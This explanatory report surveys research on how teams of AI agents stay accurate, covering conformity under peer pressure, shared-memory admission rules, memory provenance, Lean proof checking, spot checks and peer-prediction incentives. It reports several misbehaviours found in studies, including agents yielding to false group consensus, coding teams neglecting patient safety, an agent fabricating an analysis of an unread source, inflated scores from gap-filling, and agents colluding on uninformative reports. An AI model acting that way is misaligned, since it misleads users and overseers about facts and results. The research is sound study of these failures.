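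This doesn't mean that civility makes agents inaccurate, because the warm style included validating language, which comes close to training a model to agree. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Wikipedia's civility rules allow editors to write in that style, for example "the ledger starts in May 1933." A rule that agents should be supportive would be riskier, because an agent might then think it rude to correct another.

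The warmth experiments involved one model and one user, whereas an agent in a team may face several teammates who all disagree with it. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested 13 models in that position. Each model answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone, and then again after a conversation in which other agents supported the same wrong answer. GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6% to 36.0%. It reached 41.6% when the other agents played different roles, such as an expert and a doubter who comes to accept the group's view.

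The other agents were instructed to support a falsehood, so these figures measure how far a model yields to pressure, not how often an honest group would mislead it. When Xu and colleagues later questioned GPT-5 with only a summary of the conversation among ordinary peers, its error rate was 13.6%, lower than when it had first answered alone. All the other models still made more errors than at the start. Countermeasures, which included telling agents to scrutinise the sources of what they hear, reduced the group's influence by 74% on average.

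### Which rules change what agents do?

Operators can give agents rules against yielding too easily, and some simple rules work. Becker and colleagues told their agents, in one sentence, that the extra information might be unreliable. The warning raised the accuracy of the group's vote by up to 18 percentage points when all three agents had read a false passage, and it did no significant harm when the passage was true. Adding a separate agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy, probably because the other agents had already stated their answers.

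Rules about how to collaborate can help too. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) paired copies of an older model, GPT-4o, on puzzles in which each agent had information or tools that the other lacked. In one puzzle, one agent could see a map but only its partner could move. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles. They often repeated a strategy that had already failed, and they showed "excessive compliance", whereas people tend to assume that others see what they see.

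Hernandez and Wilson then added one instruction for each of the six kinds of failure they had identified, and the pairs solved 70.5% of another 200 puzzles. The software checked whether each solution was right, so the rules improved the results and not just the tone of the conversation. However, the instructions came from failures on the same four types of puzzle, and they may not help as much elsewhere. The agents could also check the puzzle again as they worked to see whether their plan was succeeding.

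Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a wider range of rules, but measured whether agents acted safely instead of whether they got facts right. In one task, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. A team of a manager and eight coders usually built a less safe program than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents.

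The agents' messages and actions suggest that each agent did its own part and left the safety of the whole program to the others. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically explained 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation worked less well for a second task, a program that recommends news articles, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models.

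Many sensible-sounding rules made no reliable difference. A group chat helped some models but not others. Having a dedicated partner, another coder or the manager review each coder's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, worked better. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work also helped, though less consistently. Doing both was the most reliable, and on the sepsis task it brought the teams back to about the level of single agents.

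All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the score reflects how each team balanced safety against cost. A team that misses sepsis cases to save money has made a bad choice, but it hasn't necessarily said anything false. The findings therefore don't show that a named lead would make an encyclopedia more accurate.

How the safety lead helped may still matter for accuracy. Teams with a lead ran the complete program on patient data more often, so they learned what it did. The written specification seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more.

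## Can admission rules keep false claims out of the agents' shared memory?

Many teams of agents also keep a shared memory or wiki that remains after a debate has ended in a vote. A mistake there can mislead agents that took no part in the debate, so operators use admission rules to decide which proposed claims to store.

To add to the shared memory, an agent reads a source, such as a web page or the log of a finished task, and proposes a short claim based on it. Software applies the admission rule to the claim and its evidence, then admits the claim, refuses it or asks for more evidence. Other agents can later retrieve an admitted claim, often without seeing its source, and may base new claims on it. Those claims go through the same rule.

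### How a copy becomes a second witness

Suppose one agent reads a newspaper and stores the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932." A second agent retrieves it while writing about the river and proposes "Traffic first crossed the bridge in 1932." Because the wording and the agent are both new, a rule that counts supporters counts two. But the second agent only reworded the first claim, so both rest on one newspaper, which relied on one misprinted press notice.

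*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) tested admission rules on simulated memories. Some were sound, and others were copied from a false source, out of date or true only in a narrower setting. When a rule only counted repetitions, 60% of the memories it admitted should have been rejected. The paper's own rule, GovMem, counts observations with a common origin only once, checks for counterevidence and refers doubtful cases to a person. It reduced the share of wrongly admitted memories to 4%, admitted 96% of the sound ones and referred 15% of all candidates for review.

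### Six agents and a store of invented facts

Qi and colleagues didn't measure what happens to agents that read a bad memory from the store, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. They invented all the facts in their scenarios, so they knew which claims were true and knew each source's lineage (the chain of sources it came from).

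In each run, six agents worked for six rounds. In one scenario, an agent reads in round two that the Croften county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that it appointed Maro Dain. In round four, a third agent receives an official record confirming Kyle's appointment. The agents propose claims, and an admission rule decides whether each one enters the shared memory. The software logs every claim that an agent writes or retrieves. At the end, a reader that has seen none of the sources answers a question using only the shared memory.

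Li and colleagues ran 100 such set-ups with each of four models. Three were small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In each run, one model played all the agents and the reader. Besides admitting everything, the main rules were:

- Majority vote, which in practice admits a claim if at least one cited source supports it and nothing in view contradicts it.
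- Independent-source vote, which requires two supporting sources after the software has merged texts that are nearly identical.
- AI judge, in which a model reads the claim, its cited sources and the current store, and then decides.
- Source-type gate, which requires a fresh source labelled as authoritative, such as an official register, and no contradiction.

None of these rules can establish whether the claim is true. An AI judge might sometimes recognise a false claim about the real world, but it can't have any background knowledge about Petra Kyle.

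| Admission rule | Reader gave a false answer | Reader gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| AI judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independent-source vote | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type gate | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The ranges cover the four models. The last column counts only runs that contained a true answer, so the two columns don't add up to 100%.

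The source-type gate did best. Its reader adopted a false claim in 6 to 9% of runs, compared with 22 to 47% for the other rules whose readers still answered most questions. With Claude as the judge, the figure was 19%, but that reader gave the true answer only 40% of the time. The source-type gate relied heavily on official documents being available. Its reader was right 90% of the time in two kinds of scenario and never in a third, where the gate admitted neither true nor false claims.

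The majority vote was hardly better than admitting everything. Agents tend to cite the source that supports their claim and leave out any that contradict it, so the vote seldom included a contradicting source. With Llama, the vote rejected 89% of the false candidates, many of which were restatements without a citation. The reader still gave a false answer in 45% of runs, because rejecting most copies of a false claim does little good if one is admitted.

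The independent-source vote admitted only 12 to 31% of the false claims, but it admitted an even smaller share of the true ones, 5 to 13%. Passing the vote therefore roughly halved the odds that a claim was true. This is partly because the scenarios included many reworded copies of false claims, which the vote counted as independent sources, so it would probably do better on ordinary material.

Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published systems. Mem0, a memory system, merges duplicates as it stores them. In the Gemma runs it merged 67% of the admissions into existing entries, but the rate of false answers stayed at 32% because it had mostly merged false claims into other false claims. A-MemGuard checks whether a claim is consistent with its sources and with similar claims in the store. In the Claude runs it withheld about a third of the true candidates. It withheld none of the false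 ones, because each came with a supporting source.

### After a false claim gets in

In 553 tests, the store held one false claim on the subject and no true one. The reader repeated the false claim in 97 to 99% of these tests, depending on the model. The models' instructions described the store as "vetted beliefs" and told them to use nothing else, and they correctly answered "unknown" when a rule had admitted nothing, so the result doesn't show that they were unusually prone to accept false claims. But an agent in a real team may be in much the same position if it sees a stored claim without the source, and then the admission rule is its only protection.

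A competing true claim helped a great deal. When the store held one false claim and at least one true one, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and both answers in another 29%. With three or more false claims alongside a true one, it gave only the false answer in 42% of tests, but there were only 24 of these. A shared memory may therefore do better to keep both sides of a dispute than to choose one too early. Wikipedia's neutrality policy allows this for the bridge's date. All the evidence for keeping both sides comes from scenarios like the Croften one, where an official source later confirms the truth.

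The software let agents contest or demote a stored claim, but none of the rules used this option, so all 1,695 false claims that were admitted stayed in the memory. The benchmark therefore tests admission without correction, which is harsher than a wiki, where someone can later correct a claim with new evidence.

To check how much harm the agents did by restating what they had read in the store, Li and colleagues also ran a version that admitted every claim but stopped the agents from reading the store. The Claude agents then proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, so about three quarters of their proposals had depended on reading the store. But the number of false claims that entered over 60 runs fell only from 28 to 27. Restatement had mostly added apparent support to errors that came from the original sources. They didn't test whether that extra support helps false claims get past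 a rule that counts supporters, where one would expect it to do the most damage.

### Would it help to know who copied whom?

In a further set of runs, one agent received two sources for the same claim. When the second was an exact copy of a false first source, both the independent-source vote and the source-type gate kept the claim out. When the copy used different words, the vote counted it as a second source, and the reader adopted the false claim in 68% of runs. The gate still blocked the claim. But the gate checked a source's label rather than whether the source was a copy, so it failed too when Li and colleagues labelled the reworded copy as a register document, and the reader adopted the false claim in 70% of runs.

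A better system might catch such copies by tracking which sources had copied which. To find the limit of this approach, Li and colleagues gave the independent-source vote a complete and correct record of the copying, which no real system has. The table shows how often each rule admitted false claims, followed by how often it admitted true ones.

| Second source | Independent-source vote | Source-type gate | Vote with perfect lineage |
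|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Reworded copy | 72% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Independent, with an official label | 90% / 100% | 95% / 100% | 95% / 90% |

Perfect lineage stopped copies from counting as second sources. It also kept out true claims whose only second source was a copy, which is reasonable, since a copy adds no evidence. But when the second source was independent, the rule admitted 95% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones.

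This is the most important result in the study, because engineers can work on all the other failures. They could verify official labels, for instance, or compare the meaning of texts instead of their wording. When Li and colleagues compared meaning, only 10% of the reworded false claims got through. The rule with perfect lineage had no such weakness. It failed because a false claim and a true one can have exactly the same kind of support. If the press office misprinted the bridge's date and the maker of a plaque independently made the same mistake, a correct record of lineage would show two independent sources for 1932.

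The result follows almost directly from the design, since the rule had information about where each claim came from but not about whether it was true. The test also used equal numbers of true and false claims with independent support, whereas independent sources seldom make the same mistake. Suppose two sources each pick the wrong one of two possible years one time in ten. If they are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree they are right about 99% of the time (0.81/0.82). If one copied the other, their agreement is right only 90% of the time. A rule that uses lineage can tell these cases apart, which is valuable, but it can't identify the 1 in 82 independent agreements that are wrong.

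The samples are also small. Each model had ten runs for each combination of truth and type of source, and only Qwen and Claude ran with perfect lineage, so the gap between 95% and 90% is a single run. An AI grader decided which proposed claims were false, and its decisions matched a person's independent labels on 87% of a sample of 120. The scenarios show how the rules handle particular traps but don't measure how often agents meet such traps in ordinary work.

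### Does the memory follow from its source?

An operator can also store evidence with each claim so that an agent can check the claim against it. How well this works depends on whether the evidence is complete and whether the agent reads it correctly.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined both problems in 400 memories that AI systems had written from long conversations. The cited passages alone didn't support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51% in the other. When Liu and Zhao searched the earlier conversation for further evidence, they found support for about 60% of these memories, which left between 17 and 21% of all the memories unsupported. A checker that reads only the citations will therefore reject many memories that the conversation supports.

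The unsupported memories often combined true statements into a stronger claim. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, has supportive friends. In the memory, she was actively building the academy with her friends' support. Three AI models, using several checking methods, admitted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories.

More thorough checking could make a model reject valid memories. When the models had to confirm four extra details, all of them true, one model's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93% to 3%, while another's hardly changed. Repeated rewriting also distorted memories. In the Gemma runs, the share of memories that misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or accomplished rose from 16% to 78% over four rounds, although other conditions also changed between rounds.

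This large-scale audit checks memories against their sources, so it can't show whether the memories are true. AI models supplied most of the reference labels, and people agreed with 96% of those they reviewed.

### Following a lesson back to the event

The evidence is closer to the facts in WikiTrace, a memory system for agents that learn from past tasks. WikiTrace links each stored lesson to a summary of the task it came from and to the full log of what the agent did and what happened (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*). An agent can open the log when a lesson is vague, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

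For example, one lesson from a failed attempt at a Minecraft crafting task wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. An agent that had only the lessons followed the mistaken lesson and failed. The WikiTrace agent opened the log of a successful attempt, saw that the method had worked, and completed the task.

Across eight sets of tasks, agents with WikiTrace scored 90.2 on average. Agents with the same lessons, but without the links or the instruction to follow them, scored 87.0, and agents with no memory scored 79.5. Lee and colleagues also measured how often agents with memory failed tasks that agents usually solved without it. Those agents failed 4.5% of these tasks with the links and 6.5% without them. Agents with no memory failed 9.7% of the same tasks when they tried again, so ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of these failures.

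The link in the bridge entry leads to a newspaper that may be wrong, whereas a link in WikiTrace leads to a record of an attempt and its result. That makes the WikiTrace link more useful, but the record shows whether the attempt succeeded, not why, so the agent can still draw the wrong lesson from it. As Lee and colleagues say, a link lets an agent check a lesson but doesn't verify it. The agent also has to open the linked records, which it did in the text-based tasks in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

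### When the evidence changes later

Some claims are well supported when they enter the store but become false later. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a software library and records that it passed. The library depends on a model, and the model depends on a signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, a security notice says that the key has been revoked but doesn't mention the library. When the user asks the agent to publish the library, the agent retrieves the old record and publishes the library without checking it again.

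The Tether system records what each verdict depends on. If a dependency later fails, Tether stops showing the verdict as a pass, and the agent has to check again. In simulated histories, agents with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had failed because of a dependency. Agents with Tether published 0.3%, and they made 37% fewer checks than agents that checked everything.

The ordinary memory failed because the agent often retrieved the same records whether or not the key had failed. When those records contained nothing about the failure and the agent decided without a new check, it published 645 of 657 failing items. Tether solves this by using links to records that the agent hasn't retrieved.

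Tether can use a link only if an agent recorded it. When users mentioned a dependency in a different session from the verdict, agents with Tether published 9 to 22% of the affected items. With one weaker model, which missed many dependencies and failures, agents published 30% even when users mentioned both in the same session. Wang and colleagues advise agents that must avoid even one bad publication to check everything if the links may be incomplete.

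Similar links would be valuable in an encyclopedia. If every page that gave 1932 recorded that it relied on the press notice, an editor could find and correct them all, but only after someone had discovered the misprint.

### Learning from mistakes in the wiki

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-Wiki, a system in which an AI model turns documents into linked pages. The system keeps a running list of mistakes, called the "Error Book". After each batch of documents, it checks for broken links, faulty references, unsupported statements and contradictions between pages. It records the likely cause of each mistake, writes a rule against repeating it and adds the rule to its instructions for later batches. It also repairs affected pages, and closes the case when a later check no longer finds the error.

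One such rule forbids adding details about a person or thing unless the cited source supports them. The Error Book produces these conduct rules from experience, and they seem to help. Without the Error Book, LLM-Wiki's scores for how closely its answers matched the expected ones fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points out of 100 on three sets of questions.

Many of the errors the system detected had little to do with facts. Links to missing pages alone made up 29 to 64% of them, depending on the documents. The system checks statements against the source documents and other pages, and Ming and colleagues tested it with questions about those same documents. If a document gave the wrong year for the bridge, the system could copy that year, find no error and get a perfect score on those questions.

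### The case for governance

The best argument for governing the shared memory is that every one of these systems leaves some decisions that no automatic check can make well. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that every shared memory selects some claims over others, even if its designers never chose a rule. Designers can keep everything, enforce written principles automatically, use tests and other measures, or have a person or committee approve each claim. The paper favours automatic selection where a good measure exists and human approval for qualities such as sound judgement.

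It also separates memories by purpose. An agent's private notes, old research material and the current state of a project need only light control, while lessons meant for every agent need evidence and approval. A correction should replace an earlier claim without erasing it, so that people can see what went wrong and who approved the original claim. In the bridge example, an editor who learned of the misprint could then see why the team had accepted 1932.

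The paper calls its architecture "a design hypothesis rather than a proof of optimality", and its evidence comes from one running system with no comparison group. Before the team introduced the rules, three plausible but false entries sat in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. Afterward, an agent invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The team recorded the incident and adopted a rule that agents should decline to answer instead of making something up. The paper reasonably presents this as learning from failure, but the case also shows that approval procedures don't stop agents from fabricating things.

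Human approval also takes a lot of work. When Qi and colleagues tried GovMem on 120 candidate memories from real projects, only 3% of the memories it admitted were unsafe to store, but it sent 69% of all candidates to a person. A much simpler rule, which referred every claim without independent support, had about the same error rate and sent 49% to a person. Qi and colleagues then collected 133 candidates from other coding agents. Two reviewers agreed on only 59% of these, and after settling their disagreements they judged none of the 133 safe to admit automatically.

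Good records can make human review much quicker. *Beyond Memory* describes a wiki that two researchers and their coding agents kept for a web-scraping project. According to two experiments in the wiki, the system had answered all 20 questions about a manufacturer from the company's web pages. Later, while testing the system against known answers in three other cases, one researcher noticed an answer whose source was listed as "Prior knowledge". The model had been filling gaps from its training, and the software had been counting replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers.

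The wiki had kept the details of every answer, so the researcher could rescore the old results without repeating the experiments. The two scores fell from 20 to 14 and 12. After a fix, new runs scored 18 each. The records made the correction easy, but the inflated scores had stayed in the wiki until somebody compared the system's answers with known correct ones.

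## What does checking against the facts add, and how much of it is needed?

The errors a check can find depend on what it compares the claim with. Comparing the web-scraping project's two experiments with each other wouldn't have exposed the inflated scores, because both gave a perfect score. The table lists the common kinds of check, starting with those that establish the least.

| Check | What a pass establishes | An error it misses |
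|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | The claims don't contradict one another | Every page gives the same wrong year |
| Source check | The source supports the claim | The source is wrong |
| Test run | The program gave the expected results in the cases tried | It fails in a case nobody tried |
| Measurement or replication | This method gives this result | The method has a fault that every repeat shares |
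| Formal proof check | The conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions | The formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means |

Consistency and source checks compare one text with another, so a claim about a bridge can pass both without anyone inspecting the bridge. Test runs, measurements and proof checks are fact checks.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the checks on AI research systems in a similar way, with formal verifiers at the top, then program tests and physical experiments, and a model's own opinion near the bottom. It also gives an example of a measurement that was weaker than it looked. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later critics questioned how it had identified them. Although the experiments were real, their success depended on a reliable way to tell one compound from another.

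The checks in the table aren't ordered by usefulness. A proof check establishes more than a source check does, but it can't determine facts such as when a bridge opened.

### Mistakes that lasted in mathematics

Errors have survived for years in published mathematics, even though mathematicians can check claims more thoroughly than anyone else because a complete proof contains everything they need. In *Univalent Foundations*, Vladimir Voevodsky (2014) described two such errors in his own work.

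One of Voevodsky's mistakes was in a paper he wrote in 1992 and 1993. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research, and none of them noticed the mistake. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the subject while a colleague, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma, as stated, could not be saved. A weaker lemma was enough for every application, and a corrected argument appeared in 2006. His explanation was that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

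The other error lasted longer. Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov published a theorem in 1989, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper arguing that it couldn't be true. Like a consistency check, Simpson's counterexample showed that one of the two papers was wrong but not which, because he couldn't identify the faulty step in the 1989 proof. Other researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov, who by then had strong reputations. Voevodsky was sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

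Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* calls two errors in about 60 papers "not a bad margin". But the faulty lemma had already scared Voevodsky, and around 2000 he began looking for a practical proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, the proof assistant most mathematicians in this story use, a core program called the kernel checks every step. This takes so much work because a proof for human readers skips many obvious steps, while a Lean proof must include them all, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains. Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days and 13 million lines of code to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

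In October 2026 the company Axiom Math did the same for an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists every finite simple group. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

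The agents couldn't get past a step that didn't follow, so their work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy, the most serious of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

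An encyclopedia that listed the theorem as true was accurate all along, even though the argument for the theorem was faulty. The bridge entry was the opposite case, where sound conduct supported a false claim. The classification survived the check, which also reflects well on how mathematicians usually work.

A formal check may add little for a theorem that experts have studied for decades. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, already thought the existing proof was 99.9% likely to be correct. At that level of confidence, a check can remove only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty. A check adds more for results that few people have read. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and three of those without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error.

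### What people still have to judge

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. Buzzard gives an example in a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of Lean code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

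People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would state a case that mathematicians proved centuries ago. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader could mistake it for a proof of the whole theorem.

Readers of OpenAI's papers could make a similar mistake. Buzzard reports on Xena that, of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more.

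Reading the formal statement can be hard work. Axiom's final theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November 2026 Buzzard hadn't yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proved it. This makes sense, because if the definition of one of the groups on the list were wrong, the real group would presumably be missing, and nobody could prove the list complete.

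The same care applies to reusing a result from a formal proof. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, confirms that Anthropic's final statement is the right one, but shows that some intermediate results, though sufficient for the proof, are narrower than those in the cited papers. An encyclopedia that copied one of these narrower results under the original paper's title would claim more than Lean had checked.

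### Who checks the checkers?

One could object that checking is conduct too. Whoever opens the ledger, runs the test or writes the formal statement may be careless or dishonest. A second person could check the first, but then somebody would have to check the second, and so on without end.

The objection is right that no check gives a guarantee. The Lean Language Reference lists assumptions that remain even after the strictest procedure it recommends, including that Lean's logic is sound and that the checking programs don't all share a bug. Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of error that can let a proof assistant accept an invalid proof.

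But even a fallible check can provide information that a conduct record can't. A clerk might make a mistake in the ledger, but the year it starts still depends on the year the bridge opened. Several checks provide more information than one if their errors are independent. Lean's strictest procedure runs a proof through several checkers written by different people, so a bug in one won't let an invalid proof through unless all the others fail on it too.

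People can also measure how often a check goes wrong by planting errors, for example by changing a correct formula in a copy of a paper. They already know the new formula is wrong, so they don't need another round of checking. Bianchi and colleagues found this way that their AI checker caught 60% of planted mistakes, and Magnus tested Wikipedia's editors in the same way. The figures are approximate, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but they are enough to work out whether a checker is worth using.

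### Working with an imperfect checker

Suppose 5% of an encyclopedia's entries are false, and a checker flags 80% of the false entries and 10% of the true ones. For 1,000 entries, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True entries | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All entries | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%, because there are so many more true entries than false ones to flag. Yet removing every flagged entry leaves 865 entries, of which only 10 are false, or about 1.2%. So a checker whose flags are mostly wrong can still cut the error rate by more than three quarters, but the encyclopedia also loses 95 true entries.

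Having a person check each flagged entry would work better. She would check 135 entries instead of 1,000, and if she judged them all correctly, the encyclopedia could keep the 95 true ones. The error rate would then be about 1%.

Running the same checker again on the 865 unflagged entries would be less useful. Even if its new mistakes were independent of its old ones, it would flag 8 of the 10 remaining false entries along with about 86 true ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. As the encyclopedia becomes more accurate, a larger share of the checker's flags is wrong.

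Google DeepMind's Formal Papers project, released in December 2026, raises the same problem on a large scale. Its AI translates mathematics and computer science papers into Lean, and sometimes finds a counterexample to a result. According to miho's Czech news report *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, the collection holds 25,031 works, and the AI reported refuting main results in about 4% of them. 新智元's Chinese report *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) puts the number of flagged papers at 1,109.

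Those 1,109 possible errors are unconfirmed. Lean can verify a counterexample, but the AI may have mistranslated the theorem, overlooked a condition or worked from an old version of the paper. 新智元 compares this to a pupil who copies down a problem wrongly and then solves the wrong problem perfectly. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* also cautions that people still need to check that the Lean statements match the papers.

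The number of flags means little without the rate of false alarms. If the AI wrongly refuted 3% of sound papers, roughly 750 of the 1,109 flags would be mistaken. At 1%, about 250 would be.

Single flags can still be useful. In a paper on Bayesian learning, part of the argument assumed that a certain quantity reaches its minimum. The AI produced a curve that falls towards zero forever without reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved a corrected version. It also objected to a claim in a *Journal of Modern Dynamics* paper that certain averages approach one. In the AI's counterexample, their real part stays at one half. miho notes that the disputed claim is also in the published version, so a specialist knows exactly which claim to check.

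### How far do spot checks go?

An encyclopedia doesn't have to check every entry to learn how many are false. Suppose somebody checks 300 entries chosen at random and finds no errors. If a share e of all the entries were false, the probability of such a clean sample would be

(1 − e)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time, and at higher error rates this would be even less likely. So if 300 checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the encyclopedia's error rate is below about 1%. With n checks and no errors, the limit at the same confidence is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. The size of the encyclopedia hardly matters, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for a million entries as for ten thousand.

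This works only if the sample is random and the checks are sound. If the checks catch only 80% of false entries, the limit rises to about 1.2%. If the checker only compares entries with their sources, the limit applies to unsupported entries rather than false ones, and the bridge's wrong date would count as correct.

A spot check also estimates how many entries are false without showing which of the unchecked entries are false. If 1% of a million entries are false, that is 10,000 errors, and a sample that turns up no errors identifies none of them. That may be good enough for the opening dates of bridges. But a driver who wants to take a heavy lorry across a bridge should check its load limit rather than rely on the encyclopedia's average accuracy.

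Spot checks can also show how useful a conduct rule is. In the earlier opening-dates example, 14% of dates with a good record were wrong, as were half of those with a bad record. Anyone who checked 300 of each would expect to find about 43 errors in the first group and 150 in the second. These results would show how far to trust a good record, and repeating the checks each year would show whether contributors had learned to fake one.

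### When does the risk of a check make care worthwhile?

Random checks can also influence contributors who care mainly about their own interests. Suppose that looking up the facts costs a contributor an effort c and lowers the chance that the entry is false from q₀ to q₁. The encyclopedia checks each entry with probability p and imposes a penalty L if it is false. A careless contributor then expects to lose p q₀ L, while a careful one expects to lose p q₁ L plus the effort c. Care is the better choice when

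p > c / [(q₀ − q₁) L].

Suppose looking up a date takes half an hour and reduces the chance of an error from 20% to 5%. The penalty is a ban that the contributor would work 50 hours to avoid. Looking up the date is then worth the time if p is more than 0.5/(0.15 × 50), or 6.7%, about one entry in 15.

An imperfect checker has to check more often. If it flags 80% of false entries and 10% of true ones, we must divide the right-hand side by the difference, 0.7, which raises the threshold to 9.5%. If it flags true and false entries equally often, no number of checks makes care worthwhile. A penalty for bad conduct records also fails to make care worthwhile if looking up the facts doesn't change the record.

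A harsher penalty could replace most of the checks only in theory, because a hoaxer with a throwaway account has little to lose. Careful contributors in this example still get 5% of their entries wrong, so a severe penalty would also fall on some of them, including people like the bridge editors, who had merely trusted a misprint.

### Rewarding agents for agreeing

Fact checks take a lot of resources, so researchers have looked for ways to encourage accuracy without them. In peer prediction, each agent's reward depends on how its report compares with other agents' reports. In the simplest version, an agent is rewarded if its report matches that of another agent chosen at random. If everyone else has looked carefully and reported honestly, an agent that does the same has a good chance of matching.

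But agents can also match by reporting something else that they can all see, according to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Students who grade one another's essays could agree by judging only the length or the number of grammatical errors, which takes almost no effort.

The bridge editors could do this with their newspapers. Suppose each earns one point for giving the same year as a colleague, and only two years are possible. The newspapers are wrong one time in ten, and copying them takes no effort. The ledger is wrong one time in a hundred, independently of the newspapers, and consulting it takes effort worth 0.02 points. An editor's expected earnings are then:

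| | Colleagues consult the ledger | Colleagues copy the newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Editor consults the ledger | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Editor copies the newspapers | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Both habits are stable, or what game theorists call equilibria, because an editor who departs from what the others do earns less. But everyone earns slightly more when they all copy the newspapers, even though more of their dates are then wrong.

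Researchers have designed more elaborate payments to make honest reporting the most profitable equilibrium. Gao and colleagues prove that no such system can guarantee this if it uses only the agents' reports, without advance knowledge of the statistics behind them, and the agents can observe more than one feature of each item. The reports alone don't show which feature the agents are agreeing on. In some peer prediction experiments people reported honestly, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

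Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler system of spot checks. With probability p, a trusted evaluator assesses the item, and the agent's reward depends on agreeing with the evaluator. Otherwise the agent gets a fixed reward whatever it reports. If the evaluator always knows when the bridge opened, consulting the ledger raises an editor's chance of agreeing from 90% to 99%. Consulting it is worth the effort when 0.09p is more than 0.02, or when p exceeds about 22%, whatever the other editors do.

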